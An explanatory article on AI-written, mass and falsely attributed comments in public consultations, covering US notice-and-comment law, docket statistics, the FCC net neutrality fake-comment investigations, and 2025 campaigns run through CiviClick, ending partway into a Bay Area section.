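# AI-written submissions in public consultations and regulatory comment dockets

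## How comment dockets work and what counts as an AI-written comment

In a public consultation, a government body publishes a proposal and invites people to respond before it decides. The main form in the United States is notice-and-comment rulemaking, which federal law requires for most binding regulations. Each rulemaking has a docket, a public file that holds the proposal, the comments and the final rule. Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write some of those comments and help people write others. *Tax Regulations* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that AI-generated comments made it harder for the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to pick out duplicates, and that the IRS had no policy for handling AI-generated comments.

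The word "fake", which people tend to use for such comments, is too broad. It can mean that a machine wrote the text, that the person named on the comment never sent it, or that an advocacy group asked thousands of members to send the same letter. An agency has different reasons to care about each case, and those reasons come from the rulemaking procedure.

### From proposal to final rule

The procedure dates from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, and its main requirements are now in section 553 of title 5 of the U.S. Code. An agency starts by publishing a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The notice must cite the agency's legal authority and give either the terms of the proposed rule or a description of the issues. If the rule is significant, the White House's regulatory review office usually sees a draft before the notice is published.

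During the comment period that follows, "interested persons" may submit "written data, views, or arguments". This period usually lasts 30 to 60 days, but can last 180 days or more for some complex rules, according to the Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013). Anyone may comment on any part of the proposal. Many agencies take comments through Regulations.gov, a shared federal website. The APA does not require commenters to disclose their identities or agencies to verify them, according to GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2019).

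Under the statute, the agency must then consider "the relevant matter presented" and attach to the final rule a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose. Courts have derived further duties from this brief text. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies how agencies work, summarizes the case law in its recommendation *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021): an agency must be able to show that it considered and answered any comment that raises a significant issue. The legal scholar Pierce (2026) writes that the agency owes an adequate response to every well-supported comment that is critical of the proposal. An agency may need pages to answer one letter with data that contradict its cost estimate, but a two-line message of opposition gives it almost nothing to answer.

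After reading the comments, the agency can drop the proposal, adopt it, or change it. It can put minor changes, or changes that follow logically from the issues already under discussion, straight into the final rule, but major changes may need a supplemental proposal and more comments. The final rule normally takes effect at least 30 days after publication.

Anyone with standing can then sue. The Congressional Research Service, in *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action*, explains that courts can strike down agency action that is "arbitrary and capricious" and can check whether the agency followed the notice-and-comment procedure. An agency that leaves comments unanswered risks losing such a case. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted to replace 23 states' ozone plans with a single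 federal plan. It set the pollution controls at the point past which further spending would do little to improve air quality, and it calculated that point assuming all 23 states would take part. Commenters, including state environmental departments and a cement trade association, warned that the point might change if some states dropped out. Twelve eventually did, after courts blocked EPA's rejection of their own plans, and those twelve accounted for over 70 percent of the emissions the federal plan was meant to address. EPA had responded only by adding a clause that kept the rule in force for the remaining states. Five of the nine justices thought this did not address the concern, and the Court suspended the rule for the challengers during the litigation.

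A year later the Fifth Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, threw out part of another EPA rule because the agency had ignored comments pointing to flaws in one term of a fuel-economy equation. In both cases, a handful of technical letters mattered regardless of how many there were.

According to the Office of the Federal Register, an agency may not base a final rule on how many comments support or oppose it. Whether the numbers may carry some lesser weight is disputed, and the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) expressly declined to address that question in 2021. AI-written comments therefore cannot legally decide a rule by outnumbering human ones, but they can take up staff time, raise arguments that the agency has to answer, and influence what officials and reporters believe the public thinks.

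The statute exempts rules on military and foreign affairs, agency management, grants and benefits from notice and comment. It also lets an agency skip the procedure for "good cause", which courts have mostly limited to something like an emergency. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) describes much wider use of these exceptions since 2025. For instance, the Department of Health and Human Services dropped a 1971 policy of inviting comments even on rules about grants and benefits. The paper also cites a count by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, in which about 31% of the final rules issued between January 20 and July 31, 2025 skipped notice and comment.

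Agencies can use two rulemaking shortcuts that still allow for comments. With an interim final rule, the rule takes effect immediately and the agency collects comments afterwards. A direct final rule takes effect on a set date unless the agency receives substantive adverse comments, in which case it must withdraw the rule. This is a rare case in which receiving such comments is enough to change the outcome.

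Legal duties outside the United States vary and are often looser. English law has no general statute requiring ministers to consult on every regulation, but when a public body does consult, the courts expect it to do so while its plans can still change, give people enough information and time, and consider the responses conscientiously. The European Union's treaties require the European Commission to consult widely, but the working rules for its online consultations are largely its own guidelines. Other consultations are purely voluntary, and the governments running them may owe respondents little. A ministry in London or a Commission department in Brussels therefore faces less legal risk than a US agency if it leaves a particular argument unanswered. In every system, though, comments take time to read and can affect the impression of public opinion.

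### How large dockets are

Most dockets are small. ACUS's *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* (2021), which Steven Balla and six other scholars wrote as background to the recommendation, gives "a few dozen" comments as its example of what an agency typically receives.

The best recent figures come from *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026) by Marcum and Paine, two former federal officials who used to read and answer comments. Their data run to early November 2026 and cover 62,432 rulemaking dockets on Regulations.gov, with 19.77 million published comments. The average is about 317 comments per docket, but hardly any dockets receive close to that number, because a small number of dockets with very large, mobilised responses account for much of the total.

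Marcum and Paine describe the distribution of comments across dockets as roughly a power law. In a pure power law, the number of dockets with more than *x* comments is proportional to *x*^(−*a*) for some constant *a*, so doubling *x* always removes the same fraction of the remaining dockets. Recent years don't fit a strict power law, and a lognormal curve, in which the logarithms of the sizes follow a bell shape, fits the tail about as well. The tail is also getting heavier, which matters more than the choice of curve. Dockets with thousands of comments were once rare and are becoming common, though dockets with 100,000 or more remain unusual.

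| Period | Average published comments per year |
|---|---|
| 2000–2007 | about 46,000 |
| 2008–2015 | about 279,000 |
| 2016–2025 | about 1.52 million |

The growth came from more comments in some dockets, not from agencies opening more dockets. Language models can't explain most of it, because the sixfold rise between the first two periods was over by 2015, seven years before ChatGPT was released. The last period includes time both before and after that release, so its average can't show how much AI has added since. Marcum and Paine also advise caution with the figures from before 2007, because agencies moved to the site gradually and dated their old files in different ways.

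Because a few giant dockets receive most of the comments, an estimate of the AI-written share that pools a year's comments mostly reflects those dockets. It may be badly wrong for an ordinary rulemaking with forty comments, where a single well-made submission is more likely to matter.

These counts also cover only *published* comments. Agencies withhold some comments, and some agencies post one copy of a form letter instead of thousands. The separate count of comments received was no more reliable. *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) showed that anyone could inflate it until September 2026.

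More than 200 agencies use Regulations.gov, but 129 do not. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the Securities and Exchange Commission, the Federal Reserve Board, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the National Institutes of Health are among those with their own comment systems. *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022), an article by the team behind the ACUS report, puts the FCC's 2017 docket on net neutrality (whether internet providers must treat all traffic alike) at almost 22 million comments by the official deadline and another three million after it. That docket alone contains more comments than all of Marcum and Paine's data.

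### Authorship, identity and organisation

ACUS's 2021 recommendation covers three types of comment. Mass comments are comments that members of the public submit in large volumes, including organised batches of identical or nearly identical text. A comment is computer-generated if software, rather than a human, produced its "substantive content". A falsely attributed comment carries the name of someone who did not submit it. ACUS grouped the three types because they raise overlapping practical problems for agencies, but it added that agencies should not treat them alike for that reason.

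The categories answer different questions, so a comment can belong to any one of them without belonging to the others. Some invented cases make this plain:

- A night-shift nurse has views on a proposed staffing rule and no time to write them up. She gives a chatbot her notes about what happens on her ward, checks the draft, and files it under her own name. A machine wrote the sentences, but the identity is genuine and nobody organised anything.
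- A lobbyist types out a paragraph against a lending rule and files it under the name of a retired teacher whose details he found on a marketing list. Every word is human. The comment is still a fraud on the teacher and on the agency.
- Four thousand members of an angling club send the same letter about a dam, which the club's secretary wrote. Each of them read it, agreed with it and pressed the button. The text is a form letter, and the support is sincere.

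A single campaign can combine all of these features, as when a contractor has a model write ten thousand different letters and attaches a stolen name to each. The net neutrality docket combined mass duplication, false names and apparent automation years before modern chatbots existed. Only about six percent of its comments were unique, and on nine occasions more than 75,000 arrived in the same second. That timing suggests automated sending, which is different from automated writing, since a script can file a human-written paragraph a million times and a person can paste in a chatbot's essay by hand.

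False attribution can harm the person named and may be a crime. It misleads the agency most when the comment relies on who is speaking, as when a supposed farmer describes conditions on a farm. Computer-generated text is hard to fit under the statute's phrase "interested persons", because a program is not a person, although somebody generally set it running. Mass comments from real people raise neither problem, and organised campaigning is an old and ordinary way to take part. According to figures on EPA rules published by Brookings, a Washington think tank, advocacy groups sponsored three and a half times as many comment campaigns as industry did, and their campaigns averaged 14,083 comments, compared with 6,556 for industry's. When ACUS was drafting its recommendation, the advocacy group Free Press published a statement objecting that agencies must not treat comments from the public at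 large like fraudulent ones. That objection seems right, and it applies equally to comments from real people who had help from a chatbot.

### AI-generated and AI-assisted comments

An AI-generated comment is one that a language model wrote wholly or mainly. An AI-assisted comment comes from a person who used a model to draft, edit or research part of it. A model's contribution can range from correcting a comma to writing an entire essay from a one-line prompt, with tasks such as translating, summarizing a 300-page proposal or tidying a paragraph in between. The finished text seldom shows how a model was used, so "AI-written" is the umbrella term for both kinds when readers can't tell them apart.

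Whether a comment counts as AI-written also depends on whether one looks at its wording or its ideas. An earlier ACUS (2021) draft defined computer-generated comments as those "generated by a software algorithm rather than a human", while the final version bases the definition on substantive content. If the chatbot wrote nearly all of the nurse's sentences, the text of her comment is AI-generated, and it would arguably have met the draft definition. It probably falls outside the final one, since the facts and the complaint are hers. Software that examines wording can at best help determine who wrote the text, but an agency deciding whether a comment gives it true information about hospital wards needs to know where the substance came from.

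Language models also make mass comments, once the easiest category to recognise, harder to identify. Agencies handle form letters with deduplication software, which groups identical or nearly identical texts so that staff can read them once. Four thousand copies of the anglers' letter become a single item with a count. If the club instead asks each member to have a chatbot put the letter "in your own words", the agency may receive four thousand texts that make the same argument but have hardly a sentence in common. The members are as real and sincere as before, but their comments no longer look like a campaign, and the software may fail to group them. GAO's auditors found this difficulty with duplicates at the IRS, which sometimes receives tens of thousands of comments on a single proposal.

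## Investigations of fake comments before language models

The best-documented case of fake comments is the FCC's 2017 docket on repealing net neutrality. The senders used form letters, lists of names and software far cruder than a language model. Reporters, data analysts and the New York Attorney General still took about four years to work out where most of the comments had come from.

The FCC had adopted its net neutrality rules in 2015, under President Obama. The rules placed broadband under Title II of the Communications Act, which let the agency regulate internet providers much like telephone companies. Ajit Pai, whom President Trump made chairman in 2017, proposed to repeal them. The comedian John Oliver urged his television viewers to write in and defend the rules, and the broadband industry paid for a campaign against them.

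### Counting the comments

Published totals for the docket range from about 22 million to about 25 million, mainly because the counts ended on different dates. *Public Comments to the Federal Communications Commission About Net Neutrality Contain Many* (Hitlin, Olmstead and Toor, 2017), a Pew Research Center study, covers 21,706,195 comments downloaded from the official period, April 27 to August 30. It excludes letters and phone calls, which the FCC did not put online. Another three million comments arrived after the deadline, bringing the total to almost 25 million. The New York Attorney General's office used a figure of just over 22 million.

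The office found nearly 18 million fake comments, which is about 80 percent of a 22 million total or 72 percent of a 25 million total. The lower percentage assumes that none of the late comments were fake.

### What the Attorney General found

The office began investigating in 2017 and published its report in May 2021. The fakes came from both sides of the debate (Arbel, *New York Attorney General*, Associated Press, 2021).

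| Sender | Position | Fake comments | Names used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign funded by the broadband industry | For repeal | more than 8.5 million | Real people |
| A 19-year-old in California | Against repeal | more than 7.7 million | Invented |
| Unknown | Against repeal | more than 1.6 million | Invented |

The 19-year-old was a college student who used automated software, according to Law Street Media's *New York AG Investigation Report Finding 18 Million Fake Comments on FCC*. Many of the comments from the unknown senders gave mailing addresses outside the United States. Only the industry's comments were falsely attributed to real people, since the pro-neutrality batches used invented ones. Those two batches add up to 9.3 million comments, a figure sometimes given as the total for all the fakes.

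The industry's money came through Broadband for America, a group whose members include AT&T, Comcast and the main cable, wireless and telecom trade associations. It spent $4.2 million on the comments, or about 50 cents each. The campaign also sent half a million fake letters to Congress. According to internal documents that the Attorney General obtained, the aim was to give Pai "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal.

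Several non-profits, including American Commitment and the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, fronted the campaign and ran their own pages for collecting comments. Those pages drew few comments, according to ITPro's *Most comments in FCC net neutrality consultation were reportedly fake*. Most of the work went to lead generators, companies that gather people's contact details and sell them to marketers. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) reports that six were involved. They were supposed to offer people prizes such as gift cards and ask whether they wanted to send a comment, but nearly all of them made up the responses.

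BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign" That Spawned Millions Of Fake* describes how one contractor faked comments. A small Californian advertising company, which the outlet identifies as LCX Digital, claimed that its advertisements had persuaded more than 1.5 million people to take part, but none of them had agreed. The company had copied about 1.4 million names and addresses from records that hackers stole and posted online in 2016. It took most of the rest, about 100,000, from a list it had supplied a year earlier for a different FCC proceeding.

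Three other lead generators, Fluent, Opt-Intelligence and React2Media, settled with the Attorney General in 2021. Together they were responsible for about 5.4 million comments, and agreed to pay more than $4.4 million and change how they run advocacy campaigns. Insurance Journal (2023) reports that LCX, Lead ID and Ifficient agreed to pay $615,000 in a second round of settlements two years later. LCX's share was $400,000, according to the penalty database of the watchdog group Good Jobs First.

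The penalties total about $5 million, all from contractors. Layers of subcontracting separated the campaign's funders from the people who invented the comments. The Attorney General criticised the campaign's organisers for ignoring warning signs and hiding the industry's role, but found no evidence that the broadband companies had "direct knowledge of fraud" and concluded that they had not broken New York law.

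### The synonym template

The first strong evidence of large-scale fabrication came from the text of the comments. In November 2017, the data scientist Jeff Kao published an analysis on HackerNoon that identified 1.3 million pro-repeal comments a program had assembled from a single template. Almost no two were identical, so a search for exact copies would have missed them.

Kao first removed exact duplicates to shrink the data. He ran every comment through a hash function, which turns a text into a short code that is the same for identical texts. This reduced more than 22 million comments to 2,955,182 distinct texts. Many of these differed only by a signature or a few characters, so he then grouped them by meaning.

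To do this he used word vectors, lists of numbers that software assigns to words so that words with similar uses get similar numbers. "Costly" and "expensive" end up close together, while "costly" and "purple" do not. Kao represented each comment by the average of its word vectors:

*d* = (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₙ) / *n*

Here *n* is the number of words in the comment and *v*₁ to *v*ₙ are the vectors of those words. Two comments can have very similar averages even if they share few words. Clustering software then found nearly 150 groups of comments whose averages lay close together. In the largest pro-repeal group, every comment made the same argument in the same slightly stilted tone.

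An invented sentence about a farm rule shows how such a template works:

> I {urge | ask | call on} the agency to {scrap | withdraw | drop} this {costly | wasteful | expensive} rule, which {hurts | harms | punishes} {family farms | small farmers}.

The program picks one option from each pair of braces. One run gives "I urge the agency to scrap this costly rule, which hurts family farms." Another gives "I call on the agency to withdraw this wasteful rule, which punishes small farmers." The sentence has 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 162 possible versions. A comment with six sentences like this has 162⁶ versions, or about 18 trillion, so a campaign can send a million comments and almost never send the same one twice.

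The two sample sentences look like the work of two people, but their average vectors are close because each swapped word has a near-synonym in the same place. Once the clustering had grouped such texts, Kao wrote a regular expression, a search pattern that lists the words allowed at each position. A pattern for the farm sentence would match all 162 versions and almost nothing written independently, because people complaining about a costly farm rule would not all choose from the same five short lists in the same order.

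Hitlin and colleagues found comments of this kind in a different way, by checking time stamps. On May 24, a total of 86,237 comments arrived in a single second. No two were exactly alike, but most began by saying, in varying words, that the writer was a voter worried about internet regulation.

A shared time stamp is weaker evidence than a template. The FCC let organisations upload comments in bulk, so thousands of sincere letters could arrive at once, and Hitlin and colleagues noted that there is nothing inherently wrong with bulk filing. They also warned that a text's appearance on a group's website did not prove that the group had sent it. This caution was sensible, because they traced almost 2.4 million comments to wording on the website of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, and it later emerged that this was one of the non-profits whose own pages had collected few comments.

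### From template to sender

Kao could show that 1.3 million comments came from one template, but he could not determine from the text who had filled it in. For *The New Way To Hack Democracy*, a 2019 investigation, BuzzFeed News reporters obtained records of the bulk uploads, which in many cases showed who had sent each file. They then ran large samples of the commenters' email addresses through Have I Been Pwned, a website for checking whether an address has appeared in a known data breach.

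In one group of 1.9 million comments, 94 percent of the addresses had appeared in the same breach, from Modern Business Solutions. All of the comments came from the account of Media Bridge, a political consultancy that had hired LCX to find commenters, and they included Kao's template comments. Media Bridge denied any fraud and argued that a high match rate suggested the commenters were real, since most Americans' details have leaked somewhere. But no other large uploader's addresses overlapped with that breach by more than 50 percent. In a spot check of 100 random comments, the reporters also found names and street addresses copied in the breach's format, including one address with underscores instead of spaces.

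Most of the remaining 6 percent matched a 2016 docket on cable boxes. Of roughly 100,000 names and addresses on comments there, 99.9 percent appeared again on Media Bridge's net neutrality comments a year later. It is very unlikely that nearly all of those people agreed to sign a second letter on another subject. One of the names belonged to Annie Reeves, an Alaskan who had been dead for more than a year. Her daughter Sarah, who supported net neutrality, found a comment under her own name opposing it.

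Other researchers asked the people named on the comments whether they had submitted them. Techdirt's *Two Separate Studies Show That The Vast Majority Of People Who Said* (2017) describes two such surveys. The Wall Street Journal contacted 2,757 supposed commenters, and 72 percent said they had not posted the comment. Startup Policy Lab, a research group, drew a random sample of 450,000 commenters and emailed them the text filed in their name. Among those who replied, 88 percent of the supposed repeal supporters said they had not sent it, compared with 4 percent of the supposed repeal opponents.

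The Attorney General later found more than nine million fake comments opposing repeal, although nearly all the fakes found by the second survey favoured it. The survey probably missed them because it relied on email replies. Real people whose names were stolen can reply that they didn't write a comment, but when a program made up the name, there is usually nobody to reply.

### How stance differed between copies and originals

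The repeated comments appeared fairly evenly split between the two sides. Kao counted about 8.6 million pro-repeal comments, or roughly 40 percent, among the more than 21 million in the 300 largest groups of matching texts. Most of the others supported the existing rules.

The Pew study gives a different impression, because six of its seven most repeated texts opposed net neutrality. But its ranking appears to omit a text that was submitted far more often than the top entry, which had 2.8 million copies. In a fact sheet at the time, the FCC counted 7,568,949 copies of a single sentence in favour of Title II, filed under only 50,508 distinct names and addresses. These copies probably came from the student, since their number is close to his 7.7 million.

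After removing duplicates and every comment that fell into a cluster, Kao had fewer than 800,000 original comments left, or 3 to 4 percent of the docket. He read a random sample of 1,000 and found three that clearly favoured repeal. He therefore estimated that 99.7 percent of the original comments supported net neutrality, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 99.12 to 99.90 percent.

That interval accounts only for random sampling error. Kao sorted the sample himself, and he disclosed that he had once clerked for an FCC commissioner who supported net neutrality. He also counted every comment that was not clearly for repeal as against it, although at least one was just someone playing with the system. These problems could hardly reverse such a lopsided result.

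The definition of an original comment matters more. Pew put the unique share at 6 percent, rather than 3 to 4 percent, because it matched only texts with nearly identical wording. In one of its examples, two comments open with the same sentence but count as different because one adds a second sentence. Both methods also exclude people who sincerely signed a form letter, so if one side relies more on form letters, it loses more of its real supporters from the count.

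Kao's count of 8.6 million pro-repeal comments is, however, close to the 8.5 million fake comments that the Attorney General later traced to the industry campaign. The counts come from different methods, and 12 percent of the supposed repeal supporters in the Startup Policy Lab survey did not deny sending their comments, so some of the support was probably real. But it can't have been nearly as large as the docket suggested.

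### The FCC and the court

The FCC voted 3–2 for repeal on December 14, 2017. Members of Congress and others had asked it to wait for an investigation of the fake comments. Decker reported in *FCC says fake comments won't delay its net neutrality repeal* that the agency rejected those requests in the final order, saying it had not relied on the "non-substantive comments" in question. The fact sheet had already stated that commenting "is not an opinion poll". Pai made a similar case in a letter to Senator Angus King replying to one request for delay (FCC, 2018), pointing to the nearly 200 pages and more than a thousand footnotes in which the order addressed the record.

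It is less clear how closely staff read the comments. USTelecom's *Mozilla v. FCC Intervenor Brief* (2018), which the broadband trade group filed in defence of the repeal, quotes the order's statement that the FCC "individually analyzed" millions of form and unique comments and reviewed the rest systematically. A group of law professors complained to the court that the order cited few "express" comments, the short ones people type into a web form. USTelecom replied that the professors had not identified any that raised a significant problem the FCC had missed.

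In the same brief, USTelecom cited the size of the docket to defend the FCC. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser and the lead challenger, had argued that the agency should have considered thousands of consumer complaints left out of the record. USTelecom responded that the FCC had reasonably thought it "exceedingly unlikely" that these would reveal anything missing from 23 million comments. The Attorney General later found that most of those comments were fake.

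In *Mozilla Corp. v. Fed. Commc'ns Comm'n* (2019), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld most of the repeal. It struck down the part that barred states from passing their own net neutrality rules, and told the FCC to reconsider the repeal's effects on public safety, the rules on attaching cables to utility poles, and a phone and internet subsidy for poor households. None of these points concerned fake comments. The court ruled more than a year before the Attorney General published her findings, but the findings probably would not have changed much. The challengers would still have had to show that the FCC had ignored an important argument or relied on a false one, and millions of copied sentences would not have shown either.

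The New York Times sued the FCC for data that might show who sent the fake comments, which the agency had refused to release, citing privacy. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the release, warning of genuine comment being "drowned out by a fraudulent facsimile", as Common Dreams (2020) reported.

### Which clues survive new wording

The net neutrality investigators found evidence that the text of the comments could not have provided. Documents showed who paid, how much and why. Upload records tied files to accounts, and the people named on the comments could say whether they had sent them. Getting this evidence took legal powers or years of reporting, and the findings came long after the FCC had voted. Even then, the Attorney General could not identify the senders of 1.6 million comments.

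Much of the early work relied on repeated wording, which was already becoming a less reliable clue. The Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, found that form letters were more sophisticated and harder to identify in the FCC's 2017 net neutrality docket than in its 2014 one. A language model can vary the wording much more than a synonym template can. When it words every letter afresh, as in the angling club example, a regular expression has no fixed slots to match. In 2019, machine-written comments of this kind were submitted to a real docket, on a proposal for Idaho's Medicaid programme, as an experiment.

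Modern deduplication software can still group letters by meaning when each is worded differently, but such a group is weaker evidence of a single source. Kao could infer a single source because the 1.3 million comments he grouped shared a sentence structure as well as an opinion. A thousand letters that share only an opinion could come from one machine or from many separate writers.

Clues outside the text are more reliable than clues in the wording. In early 2017, Texas legislators received more than 17,000 letters supporting public subsidies for private schooling, from a campaign that had also used LCX. BuzzFeed News examined the sign-up data and found that the supposed signers were as active at 3 a.m. as at 3 p.m. All 11 from the town of Keene had apparently signed through internet addresses belonging to Major League Baseball's media company in New York. Better writing would not have hidden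 either pattern, but a more careful contractor could have avoided both.

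## Reported campaigns and submissions since 2023

Since 2023, reporters have documented several campaigns that sent messages to public bodies through companies selling AI tools. The best-documented ones targeted local government in the United States, not federal dockets such as the IRS's on digital assets. As with net neutrality, some of the strongest evidence comes from people who denied sending messages that carried their names. The companies all advertise AI features, but nobody has shown publicly that a language model wrote the messages.

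### The South Coast gas-appliance rules

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted on two rules meant to shift sales of furnaces and water heaters from gas to electric models. The rules would have set targets for electric heat pumps, rising to 90 percent of heater sales by 2036, and charged manufacturers $50 to $500 for each gas appliance. Takemura explains in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that they would not have banned gas heaters. The district estimated that the rules would save about 2,500 lives.

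The district's board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5 and sent them back to a committee. Before the vote, the district had received more than 20,000 emails opposing them. Most items on the board's agenda attract fewer than ten comments.

The February 2026 Los Angeles Times investigation *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* used public records to trace the emailed comments to CiviClick, a Washington, D.C., company that sells what it calls AI-powered software for advocacy campaigns. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. He is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. That connection does not show who paid for the emails, and Klink did not answer the newspaper's questions about funding.

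Klink had already described the campaign in a sponsored article, Campaigns and Elections' *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*. He said he had needed "real emails from real voters", quickly and on a technical subject. Chazz Clevinger, CiviClick's chief executive, said the company had approached more than half a million people from its own database. The district amended the rules halfway through, so Klink ran the campaign again and got three times as many emails, roughly 15,000 compared with 5,000 in the first round. If every email came from a different person, about 4 percent of the people approached agreed to write, but anyone who wrote in both rounds is counted twice in the total.

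It is unclear what AI contributed. The investigation's original headline referred to an "AI-generated flood of comments", a phrase still quoted in a reader's letter in Medina and Lardner (2026), *Lawmakers will likely take no action against AI-generated email campaigns*. After publication, Clevinger told the paper that AI had not written the emails, and the headline now refers to comments from an "AI-powered platform". He confirmed that other CiviClick campaigns use the AI writing tool, but said confidentiality agreements prevented him from explaining how the company had produced these emails.

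The distinction matters because this kind of software can use AI at several stages. QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026), a repost of a Fast Company article, describes two of them. CiviClick uses AI to predict who is likely to respond to a campaign. It can also ask supporters questions, such as how a tax increase would affect their budget, and turn the answers into an email. Clevinger mentioned a third use, helping clients write their campaign pages. A campaign could use AI to pick its audience and write its web page even if people wrote all the letters its supporters sent.

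The sponsored article gives some reason to doubt Clevinger's denial. In it, he contrasted his company's work with standard form letters and boasted of "personalized 1-to-1 messages". A campaign can produce such messages without AI, by having supporters write their own letters or by filling a template with local details, but he has not said which method his company used.

According to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, district staff examined language patterns and metadata and found the emails suspect, but never definitively concluded that AI had generated them. Some of the oddities they noticed have simpler explanations. One email thanked Wayne Nastri, the district's executive officer, for opposing a rule that his own staff had written, a mistake that a careless mailing list could produce. Several messages in different people's names came from a single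 CiviClick address, which can happen whenever a platform sends mail for its users.

It is also hard to tell whether the emails changed the vote. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced it. In a promotional article, Klink credited CiviClick with making "the ultimate difference", but he later told the paper that the emails were part of a larger effort in which almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups had opposed the rules. Janet Nguyen, a board member who voted against the rules, cited the cost to households. Clevinger claimed that his side "won by one vote". The margin was two, but one switched vote would have produced a tie, so any of these pressures could have been decisive.

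### What five replies can show

The district's cybersecurity team contacted 172 people whose names appeared on the emails. Of the five who replied, two confirmed they had sent a message and three said they knew nothing about it.

Some commentators have drawn broad conclusions from those three denials. In *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments*, Nichols notes that most of the respondents disowned the emails, then describes the board as overwhelmed by a "flood of fake opposition". Nichols chaired California's statewide air regulator for 17 years, and her alarm is understandable, but five replies cannot support that description.

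Suppose the five were a random sample of everyone named on the emails, and let *p* be the share of all those people who would deny sending one. The probability that exactly *k* of the five deny it is

P(*k*) = C(5, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(5 − *k*)

where C(5, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of five. A 95 percent confidence interval leaves out the values of *p* that would make the actual result very surprising. If *p* were 14.7 percent, three or more denials would occur only 2.5 percent of the time. If *p* were 94.7 percent, three or fewer would occur only 2.5 percent of the time. The interval therefore runs from about 15 to 95 percent, which is anywhere from 3,000 to 19,000 of the emails.

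Even this range is too narrow, because 167 people did not reply and the five who did were probably not typical. People whose names had been used without their knowledge had a good reason to answer, while those who did send the email may have taken a message from a "cybersecurity team" for a scam and deleted it. Invented people could not answer. The number of false messages could be anywhere from 3 of the 172 (1.7 percent), if everyone who did not reply had sent an email, to 170 (99 percent), if none of them had.

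A larger survey of the same kind would only partly solve the problem. To estimate the share to within five percentage points, the district would need about 385 replies. At the same response rate, it would have to write to about 13,000 people, and it still would not know why 97 percent of them did not reply. The district would learn more by repeatedly phoning a few hundred people chosen at random. Nastri told the board in March 2026 that the district was considering a "more aggressive" check.

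Clevinger suggested that the three people had forgotten, since nearly a year had passed. In Startup Policy Lab's survey on the net neutrality docket, 4 percent of the supposed repeal opponents who replied denied sending their comments, and some of them may have forgotten. Four percent of 172 is about seven people. If those seven were much more likely to reply than everyone else, forgetting could account for all three denials.

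A campaigner for the Sierra Club, an environmental group, later reached four more people on the list, and all four said they had not sent the emails. That makes it less likely that forgetting explains every denial. But the Sierra Club had supported the rules, and these four people were not part of the district's sample. Pooling the two checks anyway gives seven denials out of nine, with an interval of about 40 to 97 percent.

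### The pipeline emails in North Carolina

In the summer of 2025, CiviClick's platform also delivered emails in a dispute over a gas pipeline in North Carolina. The Williams Companies wanted to lay 24 miles of new pipe alongside its existing Transcontinental line near Winston-Salem. Forsyth County's seven commissioners had little or no say over the project because it needed a federal permit, but both sides wanted their endorsement.

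Soraghan reports in *How mass emails eroded support for a North Carolina pipeline* (2025) that in early July the commissioners began receiving nearly identical messages in favour of the project. Commissioner Dan Besse put the total at 1,000 to 1,500. Some arrived at 3 a.m., and one came from an address beginning with "sexdemon".

Besse, a Democrat, and the board's Republican chairman, Don Martin, checked the emails by replying to some of them. No one who wrote back confirmed sending a message, and a handful denied it, according to interviews in Carolina Political Review's *A Fossil Fuel Company Attempted to Fake a Grassroots Movement. It backfired* (2025). The check was informal, with no tally of how many people the commissioners wrote to. But Martin said nobody had ever replied to deny sending an email in earlier letter campaigns, which provides a point of comparison that the South Coast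 check lacked.

Williams gave two accounts of the emails. A company representative told Soraghan that residents had sent them themselves from a web page, where they could check the draft first. But Mike Atchie, who handles community relations for Williams, told the commissioners that the company had asked outside "groups" to contact them. He said the senders had opted in "on a holistic basis of energy infrastructure". When Besse pressed him, he did not confirm that each person had agreed to the message about this pipeline.

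If Atchie was right, some of the emails were neither clearly authorised nor entirely invented. A woman who once ticked a box in favour of affordable energy could have her name signed to a letter about a pipeline she has never heard of. She would truthfully deny writing it, but the campaign could claim to have her permission. The letter would still be falsely attributed to her, and a commissioner who read it as her opinion of the project would be misled.

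Clevinger told Soraghan that CiviClick was only a "conduit" and that a third party he would not name had used the platform on behalf of Williams. The evidence of AI writing is even weaker here than on the South Coast. CiviClick advertises an AI message generator that it claims is 86 percent less likely to produce emails that legislative staff flag as form letters, but the Forsyth emails were so alike that the commissioners noticed at once, which suggests a fixed template. Carolina Political Review nevertheless concludes that the campaign used an AI service to deceive officials. The denials support the charge of deception but do not show that AI wrote the emails.

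This campaign probably hurt its own side. Martin demanded that the emails stop, and they stopped the same day. In late August, the board of four Republicans and three Democrats voted unanimously to ask federal regulators to deny the permit unless its safety and environmental concerns were resolved. Besse had not been confident of getting even four votes. He did not think the emails alone had caused the result, but he and Martin both said the emails had made the company harder to trust.

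### The Speak4 emails in the Bay Area

The San Francisco Bay Area campaign was far smaller. The Bay Area Air District, which covers nine counties, has been considering when and how to enforce rules that would phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes. In 2025 it received dozens of emails raising concerns about costs and asking for more economic analysis first.

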